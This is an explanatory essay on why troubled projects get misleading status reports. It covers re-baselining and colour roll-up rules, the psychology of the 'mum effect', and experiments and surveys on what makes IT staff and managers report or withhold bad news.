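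There are good reasons to re-baseline a project. Once everyone knows that a June deadline is impossible, an executive learns little about whether the team is meeting its current commitments by comparing progress with that date. GAO accepts changes in a project's scope or funding as valid reasons, but warns that agencies can also re-baseline to mask overruns and delays.

In 2008, GAO surveyed the managers of 180 major federal IT projects and estimated that agencies had re-baselined 48% of such projects, and 51% of those at least twice. Managers most often cited changes in requirements, objectives or scope (55%) and changes in funding (44%). The survey can't show how many managers were hiding something, since those who were would be unlikely to say so on a government questionnaire.

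The UK's Mobile Infrastructure Project shows how a new baseline can make a large shortfall look like success. The government planned to build 575 phone masts for £150 million, bringing coverage to 60,000 premises. It later cut the target to 40 masts, then built 75 for £36 million and reached 7,199 premises. According to the National Audit Office's *Projects leaving the Government Major Projects Portfolio* (2018), the final review rated the project green against the new baseline, and a later evaluation also used only the revised targets. The project built 88% more masts than the revised target, but only 13% of the number first planned. On these figures, it cost about £5,000 per premises, twice the original estimate.

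A government can also take a project off the scale altogether. In 2013–14 Universal Credit, a troubled reform of welfare payments, received the rating "reset" instead of one of the five colours. IBTimes UK reported that no other project had received it. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, the Public Accounts Committee worried that the rating might have been an attempt to prevent scrutiny. The committee accepts that a project may need a reset, but in 2023 it warned that staff may be too afraid to report problems promptly, which makes it harder to tell when one is needed (Owen, 2023, *Honesty needed over problematic major projects, PAC says*).

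The simplest remedy is to report against both the original baseline and the current one. Congress required the US Department of Defense to report cost growth this way after GAO found that re-baselining there "resets the measurement of cost growth to zero".

### Roll-up rules

Large projects consist of several workstreams, and somebody has to combine their colours into one. Suppose nine of a project's ten workstreams are green and one is red. Score green as 1, amber as 3 and red as 5, and call the project green if the average is below 2 and red if it is above 4. The average is (9 × 1 + 1 × 5) ÷ 10 = 1.4, so the project is green, and its overall colour hides the red workstream. A worst-case rule, which gives the project the colour of its worst workstream, would make it red.

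| Red workstreams (the rest green) | Average score | Averaging rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | Green | Red |
| 2 | 1.8 | Green | Red |
| 3 | 2.2 | Amber | Red |
| 8 | 4.2 | Red | Red |

Under this averaging rule, the project doesn't turn amber until three workstreams are failing. That is a serious flaw if the only red workstream is the database on which the other nine depend.

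The worst-case rule has the opposite problem. If each of ten workstreams independently has a 10% chance of being red in a given month, the project will be red 65% of the time, and executives will soon stop paying attention. A workstream leader also knows that her red will turn the whole project red, which may make her less willing to report it. The Regulatory Policy Committee uses a worst-case rule, giving a red if any of three parts of an assessment is inadequate. That seems reasonable with so few parts, all of them essential.

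The UK's major projects are a real example of averaging, though across a portfolio rather than within a project. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority scored each project from 1 (green) to 5 (red) and used the average to describe the portfolio's health. In 2021–22 the average improved slightly while the number of reds reached its ten-year high. The authority published both facts, but a reader who saw only the average would have missed the increase in reds. The change of scale also makes the average harder to interpret, because moving a project from amber/red to amber improves its score even if the project itself hasn't changed.

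NISTA's reviewers use neither rule and judge the project as a whole. They can give a low rating to a project whose parts are each excellent but don't fit together, a problem no formula based on the parts would detect. But they must still publish a single colour. Printing "nine green, one red" beside it would preserve most of what averaging loses.

### How much of this has anyone tested?

The roll-up effect follows from arithmetic and needs no experiment, although that doesn't show how many organisations use averages. The evidence on re-baselining comes from a large survey and a well-documented case. The evidence that people avoid red because of its consequences includes the authority's admission about its reviewers, but no measurement of how often this happens. The claims about vague definitions and amber as a safe choice rest mostly on practitioners' experience, though GAO's comparisons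 show that agencies' rating methods can produce misleading colours. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of the colours themselves, for example by showing managers the same troubled project and asking half for a colour and half for an expected finish date.

### The case for keeping the colours

Long reports can also hide trouble. Mochal once worked for a company whose director of IT development received a binder every month with the full status report of every project, far more than the director could absorb. A candid warning deep in that binder might have been no more useful than a false green. With one line per project, an executive can at least find the reds and ask for details.

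A colour also forces someone to take a position. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority required its reviewers to choose one colour and explain why, especially when the choice was close, which gives a sceptical reader something definite to dispute. Prose can hide trouble too, as when Ambler's managers turned his complaints into a description of a team that enjoyed its challenges.

The convention should work best when everyone knows in advance what each colour will lead to. *Pulpotomy for the Management of Irreversible Pulpitis in Mature Teeth (PIP)*, a feasibility study of a dental treatment, used colours this way. Green meant the trial would proceed automatically. Amber meant the researchers had to identify what they could fix and send their funder a recovery plan with new targets for the next six months. Red meant stopping, unless they could make a strong case that they had found unexpected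 problems and could fix them.

Such rules leave little room to argue about what counts as green, but they make a red rating worse for a manager than it is under NISTA, which offers help. Combining a loose definition of green with harsh consequences for red is best avoided, because it gives a manager both a reason to choose green and the room to do so.

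## Why do people hesitate to pass on bad news?

People hesitate to pass on bad news even when they did not cause it and have almost nothing to lose by telling it. Psychologists have offered three explanations: messengers worry about themselves, they worry about the recipient, or they aren't sure it is their place to speak. Experiments give some support to the first two, but their results conflict on which matters more, partly because the experiments measure different things.

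### The experiment that named the effect

In 1970 Rosen and Tesser recruited people for what they called a study of consumer preferences. Participants compared deodorants, according to *The MUM Effect*, an overview by the behavioural science consultancy The Decision Lab. Meanwhile, each participant overheard that a man called Glen Lester should call home immediately. Some heard that the news for him was very good, and others that it was very bad. The experimenters then left, and an actor playing Lester came in.

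*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told the recipient there was a message. However, 82% of those who had heard good news said it was good, while only 26% of those who had heard bad news said it was bad. With 36 participants, those percentages work out at 14 of 17 people and 5 of 19, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

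Lester also gave people a second chance to tell him the news. After about a minute, he said he was anxious about the call, according to Propaganda for Change's *Stay away from bad news!* (2014), a post by psychology students at the University of Warwick. Most people with bad news still told him only to call home, without saying what they knew about why. An executive who gets an amber rating for a red project similarly learns that something needs attention but not how serious it is.

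In a 1972 follow-up, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague found that people will repeat bad news to someone it doesn't affect. Each participant sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. After both actors left, the news came by phone, and then one of them returned. When the actor expecting the news returned, every participant with good news passed it on, but only half of those with bad news did. When the other actor returned, 85% of participants said that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. If staff behave the same way, they may discuss a project's troubles freely with each other long before anyone tells the executive.

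Bad news might also travel more slowly because people rush to share good news. *Breaking Good and Bad News* (Dibble and Levine, 2010) tested this by having 114 participants give a stranger a high, middling or low test score. Dibble's 2008 doctoral dissertation, *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants. Participants became slower and more reluctant as the score fell, with middling scores in between, which suggests that people are both keen to share good news and reluctant to share bad news. Executives could therefore hear good news first even in an organisation where nobody hides anything.

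### Three explanations and their predictions

Tesser and Rosen reviewed the research in 1975 and listed several possible motives, which fall into three groups.

People may hesitate because they are worried about themselves. They may fear that the recipient will think badly of them, feel guilty about being the one to tell, or be unwilling to put themselves in a suitably sombre mood. They may also worry about upsetting the recipient. Or they may be unsure what is proper, not knowing whether they are the right person to deliver the news or whether they should deliver it at all.

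These explanations lead to different predictions about how much a messenger will hesitate:

| | Messenger is anonymous | Recipient is a stranger, not a friend | Messenger is not to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about oneself | Much less, since nobody can judge him | More, since a friend already knows what he is like | Less, unless he expects blame anyway |
| Worry about the recipient | No change | Less, since he cares less about a stranger | No change |
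| Uncertainty about what is proper | No change, since the rules are no clearer | More, since a stranger's affairs are less clearly his business | No change, unless it is his job to tell |

The first row isn't clear-cut, because guilt and the wish to avoid a sombre mood are worries about oneself that don't need an audience, so they could survive anonymity. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a later experiment by Dibble, criticises earlier studies for confusing two questions: whether the reluctance is a public display or a private discomfort, and whether it serves the messenger or the recipient. Hiding the messenger helps answer the first question but can't settle the second.

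### Anonymous messengers

In 1987, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested whether people hesitate more to give bad news when the recipient can see them. Participants told a test-taker, who was secretly working with the experimenters, whether he had passed or failed an intelligence test. Some participants believed he could see them, and others believed he couldn't. According to Dibble, participants took longest when they had to report a failure to someone they thought could see them. The other three groups did not differ reliably from each other. Bond and Anderson concluded that people hesitate for show, to avoid seeming callous.

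Dibble objects that people who can't see each other may also feel less of each other's distress, so the lack of visibility could reduce sympathy as well as embarrassment. The experiment also measured how long people took to deliver the news, whereas Rosen and Tesser measured whether they delivered it at all. Their measure is more relevant to executives, who could be harmed by never learning a fact but not by a few seconds of polite hesitation.

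An experiment with lost postcards suggests that people are somewhat reluctant to pass on bad news even without an audience. O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979), in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each message was either favourable or unfavourable to the recipient, and either important or unimportant. When the message was important, people returned more of the favourable cards than the unfavourable ones, except in Madrid. When it was unimportant, whether the news was favourable made no difference to how many cards they returned.

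Someone who finds a postcard can send it on anonymously, so fear of the recipient's judgement is a poor explanation for this result. The finders may have wanted to spare a stranger, or doubted that they should interfere. The experiment also seems to have had no neutral cards, so the finders may just have been keener to pass on good news. An anonymous reporting channel may remove the fear of being judged but leave other reasons for silence in place.

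### Friends and strangers

Bond and Anderson's participants were strangers to the test-taker, which may have made sympathy weaker than usual. For his dissertation, Dibble therefore compared strangers with friends, in an experiment he and Levine later published as *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013). In each of 165 pairs of women, one took a bogus test of how well she read other people's body language, and the other marked it and told her the result. The experimenter secretly replaced the answers with a sheet that scored 30% or 85%, and the marker read in her instructions that a low score might indicate social awkwardness.

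Dibble timed the markers from when they received the sheet until they first spoke to the test-taker. They took an average of 137 seconds with bad news and 100 seconds with good news. These times include the marking, but he doubts that ticking off more wrong answers could account for a gap of over 30 seconds.

When the news was bad, markers took 143 seconds for a stranger and 130 for a friend. That difference fits worry about oneself, but it could easily be due to chance. Markers who described themselves as more sympathetic to others also took slightly longer, which fits worry about the recipient, although the correlation was only 0.16. The 2013 paper describes the results as more consistent with worry about how one looks to others. That interpretation seems reasonable, but the evidence is weak, and the dissertation allowed that both motives could play a part.

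The recordings of these conversations may be more useful to someone who reads status reports. Markers questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. A project manager can soften bad news in the same way, by reporting a missed milestone and adding that the date was never realistic. He may be right, but an executive should notice if he raises such doubts only about milestones he misses.

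Dibble's later experiment had the opposite result. He asked students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's mark on an exam the friend had to pass to graduate, and that the friend then asked, in person, by text or by email, whether they knew the result. Among the 309 students in the analysis, average reluctance on a seven-point scale was 5.4 when the friend had failed and 2.3 when the friend had passed, and how the friend asked made no difference.

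Students who feared distressing the friend were much more reluctant to pass on the bad news. With the other fears held constant, the standardised coefficient linking this fear to reluctance was 0.79, compared with 0.12 for fear of being blamed. Fear of being judged badly had no reliable link with reluctance.

These students were imagining a close friend who had failed her own exam, so they had little reason to expect blame. They were also reporting their own motives, and Bond and Anderson suspected that people who explain their silence like to present themselves as caring. Dibble's method can't rule that out. The behavioural experiments avoid this problem, but timing a delay doesn't show what caused it. I think both motives are probably real, and that which matters more depends on who the recipient is and what he can do to the messenger.

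### When telling is the messenger's job

These experiments have focused less on uncertainty about what is proper. It does not explain the 1970 result very well, because the two groups said they felt equally responsible for passing on the message. They might still have doubted whether they should reveal what kind of news it was.

If uncertainty matters, people should be less reluctant to pass on bad news when they have a clear duty to speak. Head and colleagues asked 35 students to play middle managers who had to tell subordinates whether the company had approved their budget requests. They expected the students to send refusals by memo, but the students most often chose to deliver them face to face. Head and colleagues also describe a 1979 laboratory study by Cynthia Fisher, in which superiors gave feedback faster when a subordinate had performed badly than when he had performed well.

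But people can delay bad news even when they have a duty to deliver it. Dibble cites a 1971 study in which workers at an agency for disabled people took longer to communicate a decision to refuse aid than a decision to grant it. The delays occurred in real work rather than role play, although refusals may also take longer to prepare.

All these messengers were giving news to subordinates or clients, who had less power than they did. A project manager who reports to an executive has a similar duty, but the executive can damage the manager's career.

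People also seem less reluctant to pass on some kinds of bad news. Weenig, Groenenboom and Wilke (2001), in *Bad News Transmission as a Function of the Definitiveness of Consequences*, point out that research on rumours sometimes finds less reluctance than the mum effect would suggest. As the title indicates, they looked at whether reluctance depends on how definite the consequences are. An early warning that a project may finish late resembles a rumour because its consequences are not yet definite, and the team might still recover. Rosen and Tesser's result may therefore be a better guide to how people report failures than to how they report risks.

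### Do people dislike the messenger?

Messengers have some reason to worry about themselves. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments, which found that people tend to dislike innocent bearers of bad news. In one, a messenger told participants the result of a random draw, and participants rated messengers who brought bad news as relatively unlikeable. The researchers had registered their plan for this experiment in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

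People who deliver bad news may be right to expect a worse reception even when nobody could reasonably blame them for it, as with the result of a random draw. Worry about themselves can therefore explain why blameless people hesitate.

In two further experiments, John and colleagues varied the messenger's motives separately from the news. Recipients of bad news disliked the messenger less when they knew that he meant well. This suggests that suspicion about motives causes some of the dislike, and that a messenger can reduce it. The hesitation that Bond and Anderson observed might help by showing that the messenger takes no pleasure in the news.

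Finding someone less likeable is much milder than demoting or dismissing him, so these results don't measure how often messengers suffer real harm. But an executive who likes a manager less may give him a worse review or a less attractive next project without deciding to punish him.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Rosen and Tesser deliberately excluded most of what a project manager has to think about. According to The Decision Lab, they wanted to rule out the effects of how the recipient had treated the messenger before, the two people's roles, the messenger's connection to the news, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it. This was a sensible way to show that bad news alone can make people hesitate, but it means their 26% figure can't be used to estimate how many project managers would report red.

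A project manager is responsible for the work he reports on. Lester's messengers might have feared looking callous, but a manager with a failing project may fear looking incompetent, and the executive could have good reason to think he is. Managers are therefore likely to worry more about themselves than the messengers in these experiments did. They may worry less about the recipient, since a delayed payroll system is a smaller personal blow to an executive than bad news from home was to Lester.

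Unlike a participant in the 1970 experiment, a project manager also has to report again next month. If he leaves a problem out of his March report, he must decide in April whether to reveal it, and by then he would have to admit his earlier silence too. But repeated reports also give an executive time to learn that the manager means well, which should make her less likely to hold bad news against him. Experiments with only one message can't show which of these effects is larger.

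The later experiments on IT projects include some of these pressures, as does a 1986 survey by Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani. They asked over 300 employees of a large public utility about reporting to their own supervisors. Employees who trusted their supervisor and found him supportive said they distorted information less, and were especially less likely to withhold it. Those who were unsure what their role required said they distorted it more, so uncertainty about what is proper may matter more at work than it seems to in the laboratory. The survey relied on employees' own accounts at one organisation, and some of them may have lost trust in a supervisor after finding that they could not be honest with him.

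## What makes project staff speak up or stay silent?

When researchers ask people to imagine working on a troubled IT project, participants say they are more willing to report the problems if silence would harm many others, an outside supplier is to blame, the deadline is close or they trust their supervisor. They say they are less willing if the organisation punishes people who bring bad news, or if they could keep the problems hidden for a long time. These participants had an imagined job and boss to consider, unlike the people who had a message for Glen Lester.

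Most of the experiments test two or three factors at a time using the same model of how people decide whether to speak up, so their results are easy to fit together.

### Three judgements before speaking up

The model comes from a 1985 article by Dozier and Miceli on whistle-blowing, which usually means disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to somebody who can act on them. They adapted earlier work by Latané and Darley on when bystanders step in to help. Park (2007), in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, a doctoral dissertation that Keil supervised, applies the model to any serious problem on an IT project, whether or not anybody has done wrong. Once a person knows about the problem, she makes three judgements:

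1. whether somebody ought to report it
2. whether reporting it is her own responsibility
3. whether she is willing to report it.

A tester who finds that a new payroll system miscalculates tax could stop at any of these points. She may think nobody needs to report the error because later testing will catch it. She may think her boss should know, but that telling him is the test manager's job. Or she may accept that it is her job and still keep quiet because the last person who delayed a release lost his contract. Her boss hears nothing in any of the three cases, but a clearer job description would help only in the second.

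Park measured each judgement with three questions, which participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7. For willingness, he asked how likely they were to tell the boss immediately, to go to the boss by themselves, and to avoid telling the boss.

In two of his experiments, people who felt more strongly that somebody should report the problem also felt more responsible for reporting it, and those who felt more responsible were more willing to report it. The standardised coefficients for these links were 0.61 and 0.49 in one experiment and 0.58 and 0.57 in the other. A coefficient of 0.5 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the first measure score half a standard deviation higher on the next, with the model's other factors held constant.

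These links don't show that people make the judgements in this order, since participants answered all the questions in one sitting. People may also skip steps. If seeing a problem as serious made people willing to report it only through the two judgements in between, the correlation between seriousness and willingness would be roughly the product of the correlations along the chain. In Park's data on a dangerous software bug, that product is 0.49 × 0.66 × 0.67, or about 0.2, but the actual correlation was 0.57. Many participants apparently went straight from seeing the danger to being willing to report it. The model is probably more useful as a list of points where reporting can fail than as a description of how people think.

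### How much harm silence would do

Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) ran the first of these experiments in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*. They varied how much damage would follow if the participant kept quiet and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen on the project. They asked about reporting inside and outside the organisation, and found signs that people treat the two differently. According to Park, the damage was to the company's finances, and the model explained 24% of the variation in willingness to report.

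Park, Keil and Kim later looked at harm to the public in *The effect of IT failure impact and personal morality on IT project reporting behavior* (2009). In the version of the experiment in Park's dissertation, 155 undergraduates imagined that they had found a serious bug in software due for release the following week. About half read that the bug could make a radiation machine give cancer patients a lethal dose. The others read that it could make an investment program put all of a client's money into very risky shares and bankrupt him. In both scenarios, some participants read that the bug would affect 99% of patients or clients, and others read that it would affect one in a billion.

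The rest of the story gave participants good reasons to stay silent. The boss disliked hearing about bugs, the company had fired people for reporting them, and nobody would ever know that the participant had found this one. However, the participant had not caused the bug and faced no personal liability, and the company would stay financially sound whatever happened.

The average willingness to report, out of 7, was:

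| | 99% affected | One in a billion affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal radiation | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Bankruptcy | 5.9 | 4.7 |

The number of people at risk made a difference of about 1.1 points. Whether they would die or go bankrupt made no reliable difference to how serious participants considered the public impact. Willingness was about 0.4 points higher for the radiation machine, but that gap could be due to chance in a sample this small.

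The number at risk had a strong effect partly because the researchers chose such extreme values. They compared a bug that kills one patient in a billion, and so may never kill anyone, with one that kills 99% of patients. Almost all real projects fall between the two, and the experiment can't show whether willingness to speak up rises steadily with the danger or only once the danger is overwhelming.

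The scenario removed personal liability, which usually comes with serious harm. A manager whose own mistake could bankrupt thousands of clients has more reason to report it than one whose mistake would delay a newsletter, but he also has more reason to hide it. Park recommends that managers encourage reporting by stressing how much damage a failure could do. That seems sensible for people who only notice a problem, but it may backfire with the person who caused it.

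Park's model accounted for 51% of the variation in willingness to speak up, more than any of the earlier experiments he compares it with. Most of that 51% comes from participants' answers to other questions on the same questionnaire, such as whether they felt responsible. Judging by the averages and spreads he reports, the jump from one in a billion to 99% accounts for only about 14% of the variation by itself.

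The same participants also rated how well 12 statements described them, such as that they would never cheat on their taxes, which gave a morality score. People with higher scores felt more strongly that somebody should report the bug (0.35), felt more responsible for doing so (0.23) and were more willing to do it (0.15). Park found no reliable link between willingness to report bad news and how readily people talk to others in general. He concludes that managers shouldn't hire talkative people in the hope of hearing about problems sooner.

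This contrast is weaker than it looks. The coefficients linking morality and general talkativeness to willingness were both 0.15. The one for morality only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the one for talkativeness missed it because the estimate was less precise. The better evidence for morality is its link with the first two judgements, though participants who wanted to look good could have exaggerated both their honesty and their sense of duty. Park tried to prevent this by keeping the answers anonymous and telling participants there were no right or wrong ones.

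### Fault and deadlines

Some people find it easier to report a problem when they can blame somebody else for it. In 2007, Keil, Im and Mähring published an experiment on face-saving, or trying not to lose other people's respect, with participants in the United States and South Korea. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, being able to blame an outside supplier tended to make Americans, but not Koreans, more willing to report the bad news. When participants had no supplier to blame, the researchers found no significant difference between the two countries.

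Managers with staff in both countries should be careful with this result. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other don't by themselves show that the effects differ, because the second group's estimate may just be noisier.

Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, varied fault more directly. In the dissertation's version, 159 undergraduates imagined working on software with two main modules, one of which had a serious defect. Some read that they were responsible for the faulty module, and others that an outside supplier was. The software was due to an important customer in either one month or twelve. Park excluded another 33 students who failed a check of whether they understood the scenario or didn't finish the questionnaire.

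When the supplier was at fault, participants felt more strongly that somebody should report the defect (0.35) and were slightly more willing to report it themselves (0.16), even after allowing for their other judgements. Those who saw the situation as more urgent also felt more strongly that somebody should report it (0.22) and felt slightly more responsible (0.12). Park then checked whether urgency directly affected willingness to report and found no significant effect. He suggests that urgency may lead some people to give up on fixing the problem and report it, while leading others to concentrate on finding a solution and put off telling anyone.

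The experiment compared participants who had an outsider to blame with participants who had caused the problem themselves. It therefore can't show whether people need somebody to blame before they speak up or only need to be innocent. A third group, in which a colleague had written the faulty module, would have helped separate these explanations. It would also have been closer to the position of many testers, who find their colleagues' mistakes.

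Park and colleagues infer that employees may be more likely to report bad news to their managers when their company has outsourced the work, provided the supplier can't hide the problem from those employees. This is a big proviso, because outsourcing also means that the supplier's staff are the ones at fault, which gives them a motive to stay silent. CONFIRM's partners had outsourced the work to AMRIS and were the last to learn of the problems.

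They advise managers to emphasise how little time remains to correct defects before delivery. This may well work near the end of a project. But the result also implies that people feel less need to report a problem when delivery is a year away, which is when the news would be most useful. A manager could set earlier deadlines to create urgency, but staff who discover that these are artificial will presumably stop taking them seriously.

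### Punishment, and the chance to hide a problem

An employee will also consider what is likely to happen if she speaks up and if she stays silent. Keil and three other colleagues tested both in an experiment published in 2004. They varied the organisational climate, meaning whether reporting bad news was likely to be rewarded or punished. They also varied information asymmetry, which here means whether the employee could keep the problem hidden over time because she knew more about the project than her boss.

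In Park's model, information asymmetry affected whether people thought somebody ought to report the problem, and climate affected whether they felt personally responsible for reporting it. The model explained 38% of the variation in willingness to report.

A threat of punishment weakens people's sense of responsibility, which is slightly surprising. Perhaps people who are afraid to speak up prefer to believe that it isn't their job. Fear may also make people less willing to report a problem even when they accept that reporting is their job, but Park notes that the experiment did not examine a direct link between climate and willingness.

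Tan, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Reporting bad news about software projects*, examined the same two factors in matching experiments in the United States, chosen as an individualistic culture, and Singapore, chosen as a collectivistic one. Climate had more effect on the Americans, and the chance of hiding the problem had more effect on the Singaporeans. If this holds outside the experiments, promising to reward honest reporting would help more in an American office, and regular demonstrations of working software would help more in a Singaporean one, because they make problems harder to hide.

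The 2014 article in MIT Sloan Management Review describes a comparison of 162 American and 192 Singaporean professionals, all taking master's-level evening classes. It cites the 2009 paper on harm and morality for this comparison, and the 2003 paper by Tan and colleagues for the finding on morality. These two references are almost certainly swapped. The abstract by Tan and colleagues describes the American and Singaporean experiments, while the 2009 abstract describes a single laboratory experiment on harm and morality. Park's account of the harm experiment also reports 155 undergraduates at one American university, so the magazine's participant numbers most likely come from the 2003 study. The mistake doesn't affect the findings, but anyone who follows the magazine's reference for the comparison will find the wrong experiment.

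A comparison of two groups of evening students is weak evidence for claims about individualistic and collectivistic cultures. Americans and Singaporeans in such classes may differ in industry, seniority and how easily they could find another job, and any of these differences might affect how much they fear punishment.

In *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009), Park and Keil looked at what creates a climate of silence, Morrison and Milliken's term for a shared belief among employees that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. They used a theory that Morrison and Milliken had proposed in 2000 but that nobody had tested. According to the theory, managers who fear negative feedback create structures and habits that keep information from moving up, and employees then come to share this belief.

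Park and Keil wrote eight scenarios by combining two versions of each of three factors: the organisation's structures and policies, its managers' practices, and how much top managers differed demographically from employees. All three contributed to a climate of silence, which made participants less willing to report, partly directly and partly through the earlier judgements in the model.

In theory, a climate of silence is a belief that colleagues come to share, usually by watching what happens to each other. Participants in this experiment had no colleagues and had only read a description of the organisation. Their answers show that people can recognise an organisation where speaking up would be unwise, which suggests that a new employee could form such a belief quickly from a few visible signs. But the experiment can't show how a real climate develops or how long one takes to repair.

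The definition also combines the belief that speaking up is dangerous with the belief that it is pointless, and the two need different responses. A promise not to punish anyone may reassure an employee who fears punishment, but it will do nothing for one who expects the executive to ignore her.

### Why trust in the supervisor mattered most

The experiments so far each tested only a few factors, so it is hard to tell from them which factor matters most. Keil, Tiwana and two colleagues compared more factors together in *Toward a Theory of Whistleblowing Intentions* (2010), using answers from 159 experienced IT project managers. In this conjoint study, each manager judged a series of imaginary cases that differed in several ways at once, and the researchers worked out from the answers how much weight the managers gave each factor. Companies often use the same method to find out, for example,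 whether buyers care more about a phone's price or its battery.

Suppose a manager rates how likely he would be to report a failing project in four situations. The ratings here are invented:

| | Report carries his name | Report is anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor he trusts | 6 | 6.5 |
| Supervisor he distrusts | 3 | 4.5 |

His average is 2.5 points higher with a trusted supervisor than with a distrusted one (6.25 versus 3.75). Anonymity raises his average by only 1 point, from 4.5 to 5.5. He never has to say which matters more to him, which is useful because people often misjudge their own reasons and may prefer to give respectable ones.

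According to Keil and colleagues, the factors studied included trust in the supervisor, anonymity, personal responsibility for reporting, management's responsiveness and how well the organisational climate suited reporting. The magazine article reports that trust in the supervisor had the strongest effect on managers' willingness to expose a failing project.

To explain this, the study proposes that people form an overall impression of how far the benefits of reporting outweigh the drawbacks, and that most of the factors affect willingness to report by changing this impression. The results supported this explanation for a majority of the factors. Trust can make reporting seem both more worthwhile and less risky, because a manager who trusts his supervisor can expect her to act on the problem and to treat him fairly afterwards. Anonymity mainly reduces the risk, and responsive management mainly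 increases the benefit.

This explanation is plausible, but it also makes the result less surprising. A manager who trusts his supervisor almost by definition expects her to respond well to bad news, so trust may have ranked first because it already includes some of what the other factors measure. The ranking also depends on how the researchers described each factor. Trust would carry more weight in a conjoint study that compared an extremely trustworthy supervisor with a vindictive one than in a study that compared two ordinary supervisors.

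Still, the finding is consistent with Fulk and Mani's utility company survey, in which respondents said they withheld less from supervisors they trusted. Later surveys of actual reporting on IT projects are also consistent with it. The finding suggests that an anonymous hotline is a poor substitute for a supervisor people trust, although it may be the best option for people who don't trust theirs.

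### What imaginary projects can show

The main advantage of these experiments is that researchers decide who gets which scenario. When they assign the scenarios at random, any reliable difference between the groups' answers must come from the scenarios. On a real project, managers who trust their supervisors may also have healthier projects and less to hide, so it is hard to tell whether trust or the state of the project makes them candid. Park also argues that scenarios let researchers study a wide range of situations. Many of these would be impossible to create deliberately, since no hospital would let researchers plant a lethal software bug to see who reported it.

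A weakness of the experiments is that they measure what people say they would do. Park concedes that participants might not act as they indicated. In the deadliest version of his scenario, average willingness to report was 6.3 out of 7, even though the company had fired people for reporting bugs. Participants risked nothing by saying on an anonymous form that they would report, though some would no doubt have risked their jobs to save thousands of patients. With an average that high, very few participants can have said they would stay silent, and silence is what these studies set out to explain.

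If everyone exaggerates their willingness to speak up by about the same amount, the overall level is too high but the comparisons between groups still hold. The comparisons would be less reliable if people exaggerate more in some situations than in others. People can easily underestimate how frightening an angry boss is when they only have to imagine one. Answers on paper may therefore understate the effect of fear compared with the effect of harm to the public, which is obviously supposed to matter.

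In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia to test for differences between what they intended to do about wrongdoing and what they did. Oelrich also criticises whistle-blowing research for often relying on students, or on employees of one or a few companies, because such samples make it hard to tell whether a measure works across real organisations.

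Park defends his use of students by arguing that researchers often use them to study decision-making, and that earlier work supports treating them as stand-ins for managers when a task needs no specialist knowledge. His participants played team members rather than project managers. In the experiment on fault, they had an average of 1.7 years' experience on software teams, and their course covered the roles in such a team. *Will They Report It?* (Sajeev and Crnkovic, 2012) gives him some support. In its experiment with graduate software engineers, those with and without work experience did not differ significantly in how they dealt with bad news.

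This defence is reasonable for the first two judgements, since a student can tell as well as anyone that somebody should report a lethal bug. It is less convincing for willingness to report, because a student with a part-time job has less to lose than a manager with a mortgage and 15 years at the same company, and may never have seen a colleague suffer for speaking up. The studies by Tan and colleagues and by Keil and Tiwana are stronger on willingness because their participants were working professionals, although the bosses in their scenarios were also imaginary.

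The scenarios also leave out much of the uncertainty of real projects. Participants were told as fact that the software had a serious defect. A real tester may have seen the system fail twice without knowing why, and she has to decide whether there is a problem to report. The model starts once a person is aware of a problem, so it explains little about people who stay silent because they aren't sure there is one. The results should therefore apply better to a manager who knows he will miss a deadline than to one who only suspects it.

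Keil and colleagues, who had helped write most of the experimental studies, criticize them for a different reason. Participants could only say how likely they were to report the bad news or withhold it, whereas real reporters can also misstate how bad a problem is or what caused it. Park acknowledges that an employee also has other options, such as working overtime to fix the defect, asking a teammate for help or reporting through another channel.

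This is a serious gap for watermelon reporting, because the people responsible for it have often reported something. The manager who told his superior that Ambler's team found the project "challenging" might sincerely have given himself a high score for willingness to report bad news.

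## How do executives shape what they are told, and why do they ignore warnings?

Executives influence how honestly people report to them through their power over those people's careers, how much they are trusted and how candid they are. They are more likely to dismiss bad news if they doubt the messenger, see the messenger as an opponent or think the risk of failure is low. The evidence on honesty comes from surveys of people who had reported to real superiors, unlike participants in the scenario experiments. The evidence on dismissed warnings comes from interviews with auditors, role-playing experiments and cases such as HealthCare.gov.

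### Reports to real executives

Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and Jeff Smith published the largest of these surveys in 2009. They asked 561 project managers how they had reported to the executive in charge of a recent project, and looked at five features of the relationship:

- how much power the executive had
- how far the manager trusted the executive
- how well the executive communicated with the manager
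- how familiar the executive was with software development
- whether the two worked for the same organisation.

Power, trust and communication were each directly linked to how much managers slanted their reports. The executive's organisation and her familiarity with software mattered only indirectly. For instance, a manager may trust an executive less if she doesn't understand the work, and so slant his reports more.

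According to MIT Sloan Management Review, managers were more likely to make a project look better than it was when the executive had more influence over their future careers. They misreported more when they trusted her less, which agrees with the 2010 conjoint study's finding on trust in supervisors. Employees were also more truthful when they thought their superiors were being candid with them. Of these three factors, communication is probably the easiest for an executive to change. She can't easily give up her influence over careers, but she can tell a project manager promptly that the board is thinking of cutting his budget.

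The survey also found that optimistic bias in reporting was associated with poorer-quality reports, which were in turn associated with poorer project performance.

*The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects* (Iacovou, Smith and Thompson, 2005), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes two surveys, one of people who sent status reports and one of people who received them. In both surveys, better reporting went with better results on the task and better psychological outcomes. Among recipients, it also went with better outcomes for the organisation. The researchers followed the paper with a journal article in 2007.

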